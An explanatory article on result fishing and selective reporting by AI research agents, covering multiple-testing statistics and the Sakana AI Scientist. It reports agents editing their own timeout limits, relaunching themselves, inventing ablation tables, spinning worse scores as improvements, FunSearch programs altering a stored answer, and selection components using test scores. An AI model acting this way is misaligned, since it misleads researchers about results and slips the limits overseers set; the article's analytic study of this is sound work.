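# Result fishing and selective reporting by autonomous research agents

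## What is result fishing, and how does it make chance look like a finding?

Result fishing means running several analyses of a question, or several versions of an experiment, and choosing which one to report by how favourable its outcome looks. Statisticians have long known the problem in human researchers, usually as "p-hacking" or "researcher degrees of freedom". It now also arises with research agents, which are systems built on a large language model that choose, run and report analyses or experiments with little or no human direction between steps. Their use is already common in some fields. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used agents that write and run code.

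In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave an agent a survey dataset with roughly 152,000 respondents and asked whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. In each of ten rounds, the agent wrote and fitted ten statistical models, read the results, and used everything it had seen so far to design the next ten. About 15 minutes after starting, it picked one of the hundred models as its headline finding.

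Miao and colleagues kept a record of all hundred models, because they wanted to watch the search. Someone who leaves such an agent running overnight and reads the write-up in the morning may get much less: one model, its estimate, a measure of statistical significance and a paragraph on why the model is a sensible one. The other 99 may have agreed with it or contradicted it, and the write-up gives no way to tell. On this dataset they could easily have contradicted it. Across 4,392 models that sixty such agents fitted and that passed a review for major errors, Miao and colleagues found that 71% gave a negative estimate, which leaves a large minority on the other side. (The figure of a hundred models per agent was an instruction from the experimenters. It is no measure of how much an agent searches when left to itself.)

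### How a research agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called a harness, lets it act. The model writes text in a fixed format that names an action, such as running a script, editing a file or querying a dataset. The harness carries out the action and adds the output to the text the model reads next. Each such action is a tool call, and a call-level check tests one tool call and its output in isolation.

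An agent can do a study by working in a loop. Suppose an economist gives it a folder of employment data and asks how a rise in the minimum wage affected jobs. The agent drafts a plan, calls a tool to open the files, reads the output, decides what to do next, and continues in this way until it has something to write up. Along the way, it must settle many details that the economist left open, such as which workers to count, which months to compare, and which other variables to hold constant. A complete set of these choices (outcome, sample, controls, model and test) is called a specification. Each of the hundred models in the immigration experiment was one specification.

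The model picks its words partly at random, so the same agent with the same instructions and data can end up with a different specification on a second run. The model also keeps no memory between runs unless the harness feeds notes back in, so an experimenter can reset an agent and run it again as if for the first time. The harness can also store a log of the agent's steps, code, outputs and intermediate results, whereas human analysts seldom leave a comparable record.

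### Exploration, selection and invention

Trying many analyses is legitimate. People look at data to learn how a variable behaves or whether an effect they expected has appeared somewhere else, and much science starts this way. *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024), written for a workshop on interactive data analysis, treats the many branches of an analysis as open-ended discovery and sets p-values aside. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn also wanted researchers to explore in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), the standard reference on how flexible analysis misleads. They asked only that researchers report exploratory work as exploratory, or follow it with an exact repetition of the design and analysis that had worked.

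Selection misleads readers when they do not know about it. Selective reporting means leaving out attempts whose omission changes what the reported result means. An agent that leaves out ninety-nine rival models is reporting selectively, because readers would interpret its result differently if they knew about them. It can leave out a run that crashed on a typing error, since knowing about that run would not change how anyone interprets the result.

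Fishing and selective reporting often occur together, but either can occur alone. An agent that fits a hundred models and reports the best one, with a table of all the others, has fished but has not reported selectively. An agent reports selectively without fishing if it runs the single test it had planned, then leaves out a later check that overturned the result.

Fabrication, unlike result fishing, means reporting a number or an experiment that was never produced. An agent fabricates a result if it writes that a model reached 83% accuracy when no such model ever ran. Re-running the code is a decent test for fabrication, since it will fail to reproduce the invented number, but it is almost no help in detecting fishing, because a fished number comes from a real analysis and will reproduce exactly.

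None of these definitions depends on a motive, so they are easier to apply to software, where it is hard to say what a motive would be. This matters for people too, since Simmons and colleagues attributed their fellow psychologists' behaviour to ambiguity about the right analysis and a wish for a significant result, not to malice.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

Researchers usually judge a statistical finding by its p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one in the data if there were no effect. The assumption of no effect is called the null hypothesis. By convention, researchers count a p-value of 0.05 or less as significant.

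A p-value is useful because we know how it should behave on null data, which is data that someone has built or shuffled so that the effect being tested is known to be zero. If the analyst commits to a valid test before seeing such data, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a 5% chance of falling at or below the usual threshold of 0.05. The false positive rate is the share of analyses of null data that come out significant, so for this test it is 5%.

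The guarantee covers one test. Let an agent run k independent tests, all of them on effects that are really zero. Each has a 0.95 chance of coming out non-significant. The chance that all of them do is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95^k

When there is no real effect, the chance that at least one of five independent tests gives a p-value below 0.05 is 23%. That chance passes 50% at fourteen tests and reaches 64% at twenty and 99.4% at a hundred. The smallest p-value is also often well below the threshold. Across a hundred independent tests on null data, its median is about 0.007, which most readers would take as fairly strong evidence.

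Result fishing can produce many false positives even if an agent doesn't pick the best result every time. To test their own methods, Gunsilius and colleagues built a simple artificial selector that takes six independent null outcomes, reports the one with the smallest p-value 80% of the time, and otherwise reports one at random. The chance that the reported p-value is 0.05 or less is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.95^6), or about 22%, which is more than four times the nominal rate of 5%.

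The formula assumes independence, though, and a hundred models fitted to one dataset are nowhere near independent. They share the same respondents and often the same outcome. If two tests are perfectly correlated, the second is merely the first one over again and adds no risk. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who measures two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 and tests each of them as well as their average. At least one of the three tests came out significant in 9.5% of null samples, where three independent tests would have given 14.3%. So for the hundred immigration models 99.4% is not an estimate of anything. The true rate depends on how the models overlap, which a reader of the final report cannot know, and in most practical cases it will be lower. (Tests that tend to fail in turn, so that one is significant just when another is not, can push the rate slightly above the formula,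 but never above k times 5%.)

A hundred valid tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level produce five false positives on average, however closely the tests are correlated. Correlation makes the false positives cluster, so most datasets yield none and an occasional one yields thirty that all agree. When an agent reports as a robustness check that its finding holds in thirty alternative specifications, all thirty results may therefore come from the same chance pattern in the same sample.

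### The same effect in a model's score

Agents that do machine-learning research usually report a score, such as the percentage of test questions a model gets right, often without a p-value. Selecting the best result to report inflates scores just as it shrinks p-values.

If several models all have a true accuracy of 80% and each is scored on 1,000 test items, luck in the choice of items moves each score around the true value with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), or about 1.26 percentage points. We assume for now that the models make their errors independently. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, and the highest of 100 lies 2.51 above it. The best of 20 equally accurate models will therefore score about 82.4% on average, and the best of 100 about 83.2%, which are 2.4 and 3.2 points above their true accuracy.

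Most of the inflation comes from the first 20 attempts, an amount of searching that few people would think excessive. Going from 20 attempts to 100 adds only 0.8 points. Uneven searching can also make one method look better than another. Suppose an agent runs a standard method once and its own new method twenty times with small variations, then compares the single score with the best of the twenty. Even if the two methods are equally good, the new one will appear 2.4 points better on average.

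Correlation between the scores again reduces the excess. Models tested on the same items tend to fail on the same hard ones, so their scores rise and fall together and one is less likely to stand out by chance. If the scores correlate at 0.5, the excess is multiplied by √0.5, which brings it to roughly 1.7 points for the best of 20 and 2.2 for the best of 100.

A standard defence in machine learning is to choose between models on a validation set and then measure the chosen model once on a separate test set. The chosen model's luck on the validation items does not carry over to fresh ones, so in the example its expected test score is 80% again. This works only if the test set is used once. If an agent sees a disappointing test score and goes back for another try, it is using the test set as a second validation set, and the score becomes inflated again.

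### How ordinary choices add up

Result fishing can produce a false finding with far fewer than a hundred models. Simmons and colleagues simulated a small psychology experiment with two conditions and 20 observations in each. They drew every observation from the same normal distribution, so there was no real effect to find. They then allowed an imaginary researcher four kinds of freedom, all common practice at the time, and counted how many of 15,000 samples produced at least one significant result.

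| Freedom the researcher uses | Significant at 0.05 | Significant at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes (correlation 0.5), or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Adding 10 observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Controlling for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Running three conditions and reporting any two, or all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
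| Outcomes and added observations together | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| Those two and the gender controls | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

Together, these analytic freedoms make a false finding more likely than not, even though each looks almost harmless alone. With a significance threshold five times stricter, more than one in five samples with no real effect still produce a significant result. The number of possible analyses multiplies because each version of the outcome can be combined with each version of the sample and each set of controls. An agent that varies several parts of its specification at once multiplies its possible analyses in the same way.

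The row for added observations covers a researcher who adds data and retests only once. In another simulation, the researcher starts with 10 observations per condition, tests again after every new one, and stops when the result is significant or the count reaches 50. This alone gives a false positive rate of 22%. The equivalent for an agent would be to keep collecting data or launching repeat runs until it gets a favorable result.

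Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show how respectable a fished result can look. They reported that 20 undergraduates had listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, and that those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger according to their dates of birth, with a p-value of 0.040 after controlling for their fathers' ages. All the numbers were genuine, even though a song cannot change a date of birth.

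Later in the article they gave the full account. The study had 34 participants and a third song, which they had dropped. They had asked a dozen questions, including the participants' political orientation and the square root of 100, and had reported two of the answers. They had checked for significance after every ten or so participants, with no stopping point fixed in advance. Without the control for father's age, the p-value was 0.33. The first version is about as pure a case of selective reporting without fabrication as there is, because it contains no false statement that a reader could have challenged.

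As a remedy, Simmons and colleagues proposed that authors decide in advance when to stop collecting data and report that rule, list every variable and condition, and also give the results without any exclusions or controls they had used. The researchers conceded that these rules would not help against deliberate deception or reveal whole experiments that went unreported.

The 61% figure from the simulation is the chance of a significant result when there is no effect and the researcher uses all four freedoms. *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) notes that many later articles quoted the work to suggest a high rate of false positives in the psychological literature. The simulation cannot support that by itself, because the share of published findings that are false also depends on how often researchers test real effects. Suppose half of all tested effects are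 real and tests detect 80% of those. With a false positive rate of 61% among the rest, about 43% of significant results would be false, compared with 6% at the nominal 5% rate. If only a tenth of tested effects are real, the two shares become 87% and 36%. Likewise, agents' error rate on null data measures how much they distort the evidence, but does not directly give the proportion of their findings that are wrong.

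### When a single test is already one too many

So far, the problem has come from attempts that someone actually made. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that it can also arise when the analyst runs only one test.

Gelman and Loken's argument depends on what the analyst would have done with different data. Write y for the data and φ for the set of analysis choices, such as exclusions, controls, and which comparison to make. A researcher who fixes φ in advance and computes one test statistic, T(y; φ), gets a valid p-value. A researcher who fishes computes the statistic for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken were concerned with a researcher who looks at the data, sees which analysis makes sense, and runs only that one. The choice is then a function of the data, so the statistic is T(y; φ(y)). The researcher ran one test, but other data would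 have led to another test, and each possible test had its own chance of a false positive.

"The Garden of Forking Paths" describes an imaginary study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics problem when it is about health care than when it is about the military. If the expected pattern shows up only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it shows up only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either explanation would fit the original hypothesis, and whichever analysis the researcher ran would feel like the obvious one.

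Suppose an analyst plots the results for two independent groups, such as men and women, and tests only the group in which the difference looks larger relative to its noise. If neither group has a real difference, that single test will be significant at the 5% level 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²). This is the same rate as running both tests and reporting the better one.

A p-value is a statement about what would happen in other samples, so anybody who relies on it has to accept questions about which analyses they would have run on those samples. Gelman and Loken grant that it seems paradoxical to criticise people for analyses they never ran, but they had some evidence that researchers could plausibly have made other choices. Two papers on the menstrual cycle appeared in the same journal in 2013, with similar methods and theories. One compared days 6 to 14 of the cycle with all other days, while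 the other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. Both found significant results, and neither research team had registered its choices beforehand.

A researcher can also reply that the analysis followed the data because a paper should report what turned up. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this, but they say the researcher can then no longer claim that a result so extreme would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. They add that this matters little when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. The choice of analysis can determine the result when studies are small and noisy.

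They came to regret using the word "fishing" because it suggests running test after test until one gives a result, and researchers who knew they had not done this concluded that they were safe. The distinction is still useful for agents, which can select results with or without fishing. An agent that fits a hundred models and picks one has fished. An agent that prints some summary tables, notices that the effect is larger among teenagers than among adults, and fits one careful model to the teenagers has not fished, but its p-value is no more trustworthy than that of the analyst with the plot. Gunsilius and colleagues observe that this kind of selection requires no deliberate search for a favourable result.

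An experimenter can more or less erase an agent's memory, give it a different sample and see which analysis it chooses, which is impossible with a human researcher. Experiments can therefore estimate what an agent would have done with different data.

### Why a correction needs a count

The simplest standard tool for multiple testing is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For a hundred tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, and the chance of even one false positive stays at or below 5%. This holds however the tests are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect, because an estimate must lie about 3.5 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of about 2.

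The correction depends on k, the number of tests, which selective reporting hides. A reader who sees one model will apply the threshold for one test. A partial count can be worse because it looks rigorous. Suppose an agent runs a hundred independent tests of true null hypotheses, presents the five with the smallest p-values as its planned set, and corrects for five. The threshold is then 0.01, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of the hundred p-values falls below it.

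Agents do apply corrections of this kind to their own results. Gunsilius and colleagues report that these corrections do not restore validity, because the agent has already used the data to decide which tests to include in the correction.

A complete log would show how many tests ran, but not how far to adjust the significance threshold. Simmons and colleagues considered such an adjustment for human researchers and rejected it, arguing that nobody can say which of the many open choices contributed to a given finding, or how much. Without a fixed rule for converting choices into a correction, the correction becomes another choice open to the analyst. A plain count also treats a hundred near-copies of one model the same as a hundred different outcomes, although the near-copies are a much smaller search.

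Gelman and Loken's point also covers the tests that an agent would have run if the data had been different. Even a complete log omits these tests because the agent never ran them, so counting the logged tests is not enough. Two methods from 2026 aim to avoid the need for a count. Gunsilius and colleagues estimate a selection multiplier, which is the agent's probability of choosing a specification when its p-value is at least as low as the reported one, divided by the agent's overall probability of choosing a specification. Miao and colleagues compute an m-value, which is the two-sided probability that an acceptable specification from a declared collection gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one.

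## What did the Sakana AI Scientist do to its own limits?

On 13 August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist, a research agent it had built with academics at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* quoted an Ars Technica report that the agent had begun "modifying its own code" to get more time for a problem. NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024) quoted a different wording, that the agent was "attempting to modify its own experiment code". The difference matters because most disagreement about the episode is over which code the agent edited and whether anyone had told it not to.

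### From an idea to a finished paper

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) described a pipeline that starts from a human-written template. The template contains `experiment.py`, a small working program that trains a simple model in a few minutes, along with a plotting script and a blank paper layout. One template trained a small language model on Shakespeare. The other two covered diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, and "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts doing well on new data long after it has fitted its training data.

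A language model first proposes research ideas. For each one, it writes an experimental plan and scores the idea for interest, novelty and feasibility. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops ideas that look too close to existing work.

Aider, an open-source coding assistant that also runs on a language model, then lists the experiments to run and edits the template to carry out the first one. The harness runs the edited file. If the file crashes or exceeds the time limit, the harness sends the error back to Aider, which changes the code and tries again, up to four times. If the run finishes, Aider receives the results, writes a note in the style of a laboratory journal and plans the next experiment. There can be up to five rounds.

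Aider then fills in the paper section by section from its notes and plots, under an instruction to use only real results and real citations. A reviewer built on GPT-4o then reads the paper's text and scores it by the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A batch of about fifty ideas took some 12 hours on eight high-end processors, and each paper cost around $10 to $15. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the best papers of the four models that Lu and colleagues tried. With that model, 51 ideas for the diffusion template led to 38 complete manuscripts.

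Aider plans each experiment after receiving the earlier results, so its choice of analysis depends on the data in the way Gelman and Loken described. The system also reports timeouts to Aider the same way it reports programming bugs.

### The incidents

In a section on safe code execution, Lu and colleagues reported that when an experiment exceeded its time limit, their agent sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. They acknowledged that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing" (a sandbox restricts what a program can reach). In one run, the agent added a system call that made the experiment file relaunch itself, and Python processes multiplied until a person intervened. In another, it changed the code to save a checkpoint, a stored copy of the model, after every training update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. It also occasionally imported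 Python libraries that the researchers did not recognise.

Sakana AI showed the relaunch and the timeout edit in screenshots under the heading "The AI Scientist Bloopers". Beside the timeout edit, the agent wrote that the second run had timed out after 7,200 seconds, and proposed to "increase the timeout limit or add a mechanism to handle timeouts". Beside the relaunch, it wrote that the next experiment would now start automatically when the current one finished.

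Two of the system's creators later helped to write *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour. It adds that the edit raised the limit from two hours to four. It also says the agent worked in a "controlled sandbox", which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 admission. The 2024 account is probably more reliable, since it is closer to the events and less flattering to the people who wrote it.

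Lu and colleagues also did not report how many times the agent edited the timeout. They wrote that it "attempted" these edits, so it is unclear whether any experiment ran for the extra time.

The freedom to edit code also had benefits. Lu and colleagues had forgotten to create an output folder in the grokking template, and in every run that went on to produce a paper, the AI Scientist fixed the resulting error. The researchers were glad of this repair but alarmed by the edits to the time limit. Within this loop, though, a missing folder and an expired time limit look much alike, because each produces an error message that an edit can remove.

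### Did the agent break out of anything?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was alarmed by what he saw as an agent acquiring more computing time, storage and copies of itself in order to write a paper. In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, he connected this to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same useful means, such as resources. He called the case a harmless toy example but thought it foreshadowed real problems, and he considered sandboxing the bare minimum for any system that writes and runs its own code. Lu and colleagues were calmer, writing that bypassing an experimenter's constraints has potential implications for AI safety. They similarly recommended containers, restricted internet access and limits on storage.

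Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes Jimmy Koppel, who thought that this gave the agent too much credit. In his account, Aider shows a language model an error and asks for a fix, so when the error is a timeout, removing the time limit is an obvious fix. The original paper supports him on the mechanism, since Lu and colleagues say they returned timeouts to Aider so that it would repair the code.

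The most detailed reading came from nostalgebraist, a commenter on Mowshowitz's post who had compared the screenshots with the released code. In that code, Aider edits one file, and a separate program, which Aider apparently cannot change, runs that file and enforces the time limit. The screenshot, however, shows an edit to `experiment.py`, in lines that compare the current time with the variable `og_t0`. The released templates use the same variable for timing, but none enforces a limit there. The commenter inferred that an earlier version of the template had its own timeout and that the agent had changed it. On this reading, the agent edited the file it had been asked to edit, and the released prompts and code comments contained no instruction to leave the timeout alone.

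He explained the relaunch as a misunderstanding. The prompt stated that after each change "we will run the command", gave the command, and required the proposed change to use that format. A model could easily take this to mean that its code should issue the command. The checkpoints wasted a terabyte of storage and gained the agent nothing, so they are a poor example of resource-seeking.

This reconstruction has a gap, as the commenter acknowledged, because the screenshots match nothing in the released experiment logs and the original template might have contained a warning that is no longer there. Still, the reconstruction fits the available code better than the breakout story does, and I have seen no evidence about motive that contradicts it.

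The agent's motive matters less to study design than one might expect. Another commenter compared the agent to a junior engineer who raises a timeout to get a failing test to pass, and added that the result is unwelcome whether or not the engineer understood what the timeout was for. Any process that rewrites code until an error disappears can remove a limit written into a file it may edit.

A much simpler search can also do this. Dharna and colleagues collected an account from Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model write many small programs and keeps the ones that score best. The system compared each program's output with a correct answer stored in memory. Some programs found this answer and changed it, which made the target easier to reach. Selecting programs by score is enough to produce this behavior, without any plan to cheat.

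The released code puts the limit in the harness, so the agent can no longer get more time by lengthening the timeout inside `experiment.py`, as it did in the screenshot. This may not prevent the relaunch, because a timer that stops one process does not necessarily stop the copies that the process has already started. Without a sandbox, code that Aider writes can also usually alter any file that the person running it could alter, including the harness, so moving the limit to another file is not enough to keep it out of the agent's reach.

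### An edited limit compared with a fished result

Changing a limit and fishing for a result both alter the conditions under which a result counts. Suppose an agent compares its new method with a standard one, with each limited to two hours of training. If the agent doubles the limit for its own method, a better score may come only from the extra training. A similar problem arose even without edited limits. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that the agent had difficulty holding model size, computation or running time equal in its comparisons, and that this often led to deceptive or inaccurate conclusions. The simulated psychologist of Simmons and colleagues also benefited from a changeable limit, because he could keep adding participants until the result was significant.

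The timeout edit was not itself fishing, though. Fishing depends on how favourable an outcome looks, and the agent made the edit in the screenshot because a run had timed out. Extending only the runs with promising partial scores after two hours would have been closer to fishing.

An edit also leaves evidence that anyone can find by comparing the file before and after. Here the time limit changed from two hours to four, and Sakana AI could show this in a screenshot. Leaving a run out of a paper requires no edit. The run was ordinary, the code that produced it may be flawless, and the omission shows only when someone compares the full list of runs with the finished paper. The AI Scientist's creators told Dharna and colleagues that the agent's attempts were "easy to spot and patch", but they were talking about edits, so their confidence does not extend to omissions.

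### Errors in the papers

Lu and colleagues examined one generated paper in depth, on a diffusion model with two branches. Its main numbers matched the experimental logs exactly, but its descriptions of them were less reliable. Lower scores were better on the measure used. The paper correctly reported a 12.8% reduction on a dinosaur-shaped dataset, from 0.989 to 0.862, but it described a worse score on another dataset as a "3.3% improvement (from 0.090 to 0.093)".

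Lu and colleagues saw this as a tendency to put a positive spin on negative results. It might also be confusion, since they note elsewhere that the agent struggles to compare the size of two numbers. Either way, a careful reader can catch the mistake because both scores appear in the text.

The same paper included the results of every experiment the agent had run, some under labels such as "Run 2". Lu and colleagues found this useful for following how the idea had developed, but they listed it among the paper's pathologies because standard papers do not usually present intermediate results. For a reader worried about selective reporting, the full set of results is the most reassuring thing about the paper, because it shows how much the agent had searched. Removing the intermediate results to make the output look more professional would remove that evidence.

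Other errors on their list were more serious:

- The agent sometimes changed the metric, such as the loss function, and then compared the new figure with a baseline measured the old way.
- Some of its language-modelling ideas leaked information from later text into the prediction task, which made the scores look better than they were.
- It stated that it had used one type of processor when the experiments had run on another, which it had no means of knowing.
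- In rare cases it invented whole results. An early prompt told it always to include ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, and when it had not run any it sometimes made up a table of them.

The invented tables are fabrication in the sense used here. They appeared because the prompt called for results that the agent could not always produce within its computing budget. Lu and colleagues say they resolved the problem by telling the agent to include only results it had directly observed, but they still advised readers not to take the scientific content of the agent's papers at face value.

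In an outside test in February 2025, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, had the system look for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They supplied two ideas and the agent generated ten more. Its novelty check passed all twelve, including several well-known techniques. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven each produced a manuscript, and four of those contained incorrect or invented numbers.

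In one experiment, the agent tested an energy-saving alternative to a standard way of estimating a model's performance. It was meant to try four values of a setting but used 2 throughout, and it failed to re-run the standard method for comparison. The alternative performed better in its results, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design because the method can only save energy. In another manuscript, the agent claimed success for an energy-saving algorithm that had cut training time from 116 seconds to 115 while using more memory. It did not discuss whether the one-second difference was meaningful.

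The built-in reviewer rejected all seven manuscripts, partly for relying on a single small dataset, but missed the most serious flaws. It was poor at telling good papers from bad, since it also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted.

Beel and colleagues' evaluation was small. It used one dataset, one template and one language model, and an undergraduate did the coding and ran the experiments. They attributed what they saw to the AI Scientist's inability to assess results critically. They counted incorrect numbers in the manuscripts but not runs that the manuscripts left out, though they recommended that AI-generated studies come with logs that include abandoned runs.

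### Tree search and the workshop paper

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) replaced the fixed sequence of experiments with a tree search, partly because the first version's experiments had often been short-sighted. It also removed the need for a human-written template. The journal version, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), describes the search in detail.

Each node of the tree is one attempt at an experiment, with its code, plan, results and any error messages. The agent can debug a node that failed or refine one that worked, so the tree branches. The search has four stages: getting a basic version to run, tuning its settings, carrying out the main research plan, and running ablations. A node may run for at most an hour. At the end of each stage, a language model compares the nodes at the ends of the branches and picks the most promising as the starting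 point for the next.

The system is designed to choose a winner, which is a sensible way to search. But to the extent that the choice depends on measured scores, the winner will tend to be selected for luck as well as quality, and readers can allow for that only if the paper describes the search.

Lu and colleagues found that their automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers from larger searches. The higher scores may well reflect better research, but a reviewer given only the manuscript would struggle to tell that from a luckier pick.

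They also submitted three of the system's manuscripts, with the organisers' consent, to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which. One of the three manuscripts received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. Lu and colleagues withdrew it because they had decided beforehand to withdraw any AI-generated submission.

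The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. It would have accepted about two of three typical submissions, so its acceptance of one of the AI Scientist's three papers does not suggest unusual quality, though three papers are too few to show much either way. Lu and colleagues' internal review concluded that none of the three met the main conference's standard.

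People had also filtered the most promising outputs at each stage before submission. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without the filtering, alongside others and at greater total cost. But the success rate of one in three applies only to manuscripts that people had picked out, and the rate among everything the system generated could be much lower. The stated criteria for the final choice were fit with the topic, correct code and correct formatting, and did not include favourable results. The successful paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop devoted to ideas that had not worked.

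A negative result in one paper is not enough to show whether the system reports its searches fairly, especially when the venue had asked for negative results. The 2024 record includes altered limits and badly described findings, but no controlled test of whether the agent leaves out unfavourable runs. The controlled evidence of selection is from v2 of the system.

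## Do agents that run machine-learning experiments report only their best results?

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, ran controlled tests on two open-source research agents, AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. AI Scientist-v2 uses a tree search that picks a winner at every stage. Agent Laboratory is meant to help human scientists carry out their ideas, but it can also go from literature review to finished paper without them. In both, a component scores the agent's experiments and selects which one goes forward. If an agent reports only its best results, this component is an obvious place for the selection to happen.

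Luo and colleagues kept each system's default language models, except that they gave AI Scientist-v2 OpenAI's o3-mini for writing code because Anthropic had deprecated the default, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### An invented task

On a well-known dataset, an agent might score well from memory, since language models learn from web text that includes published datasets and their solutions. Luo and colleagues therefore made up a classification task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule labels each row "accept" or "reject". The rule combines several simple conditions that must all hold, such as exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place, or an even number of squares. The agent has to write and train a program that learns the rule from labelled examples.

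As far as Luo and colleagues know, nothing like the task exists online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. General knowledge of machine learning still helps, as it should. Inventing the data also let the researchers control the difficulty and the exact number of wrong labels, and their other tests depend on that control. But it left the agents with no research literature to guide their choices, so they may have behaved more arbitrarily than they would on a familiar problem.

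### Choosing among five studies

For the selection test, each system ran complete research projects on a clean version of the task and recorded every trial's plan, code and scores. From each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues took five candidate studies that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores, from candidate 1 (best) to candidate 5 (worst).

They made a second version of each set, reversing only the test scores by hand. Candidate 1 still had the best training and validation scores but now had the worst test score, and the reverse was true of candidate 5. They gave both versions to the system's own scoring component and recorded which candidate it picked. Ten repeats per project gave 200 trials for each version.

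A component that relied only on training and validation scores would choose the same way in both versions. Neither system's component did.

| Candidate, by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
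| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

AI Scientist-v2 never chose candidate 5 when the scores agreed, but chose it in about half the trials when it had the best test score. Agent Laboratory reacted less strongly and still picked candidate 1 more often than any other. This may be because Agent Laboratory scores each candidate separately from 0 to 1, whereas AI Scientist-v2 compares all five at once, which makes an outstanding test score easier to notice. Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

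The reported p-values for both shifts are below one in ten billion, but they treat the 200 trials as independent. The trials were ten repeats on each of 20 projects, so the evidence is weaker than those p-values imply. Still, a fall from 82% to 31.5% is very unlikely to be noise.

The scoring components should not have had the test scores at this stage, because they were in effect using the test set as a second validation set. A careful researcher might well refuse to report a study with excellent validation scores and a terrible test score because it looks broken, but this is a weak defence of the components' choices. In the reversed sets, AI Scientist-v2 chose candidate 5 more often than any other, though it looks just as odd, with poor training and validation scores and an excellent test score.

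The experiment does not show how much this inflates reported scores in practice. Validation and test scores normally rise and fall together, so an agent seldom faces the kind of conflict between them that Luo and colleagues built. If five methods each have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, reporting the best test score adds about half a percentage point on average with the 10,000 test items used here, and about 1.5 points with 1,000 items. The inflation grows with the number of candidates, and a tree search can easily produce more than five.

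The instructions were mostly not the cause, since they told the agents to tune on the validation data and described the test labels as withheld. But the harness let the scoring component see test results during the search. A developer could fix that by hiding those results until the agent has made its choice, whichever language model the system uses. A better model might ignore test scores that it should not use, but Luo and colleagues did not compare models.

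Luo and colleagues tested one component of each system on sets of candidates they had prepared. They did not count how many finished papers left out unfavourable runs, so the percentages do not measure how often the systems report selectively in ordinary use. They tested only two systems, with models available in 2025, and they warn against extending the results to other systems or fields.

### Choosing where to be tested

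An agent can also make its method look good before it runs any experiments, by choosing easy benchmarks, the datasets on which researchers compare methods. Luo and colleagues built 20 versions of the symbol task, from very easy to very hard, and gave each a random five-letter name. They listed the versions in a new random order for every run and asked the agent to choose four. Next to each name they put a made-up best previous score, with higher scores for easier versions. In a comparison condition, they removed every mention of previous scores.

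AI Scientist-v2 wrote 1,000 research ideas with previous scores in view and another 1,000 with them removed. Only about a third of the ideas named any benchmarks. The easiest of five difficulty levels supplied 47.1% of the benchmarks it chose when it could see the scores and 18.0% when it could not. An even spread would give 20%.

This is a bias towards easy tests, but it isn't result fishing, because the agent chose before it had any results of its own. The choice may not even make the agent's work look impressive, since a dataset with a high previous score promises a high number but leaves little room to beat the record. The instruction to explain how its chosen benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths" may have contributed to the bias, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the bias disappeared when the previous scores were removed.

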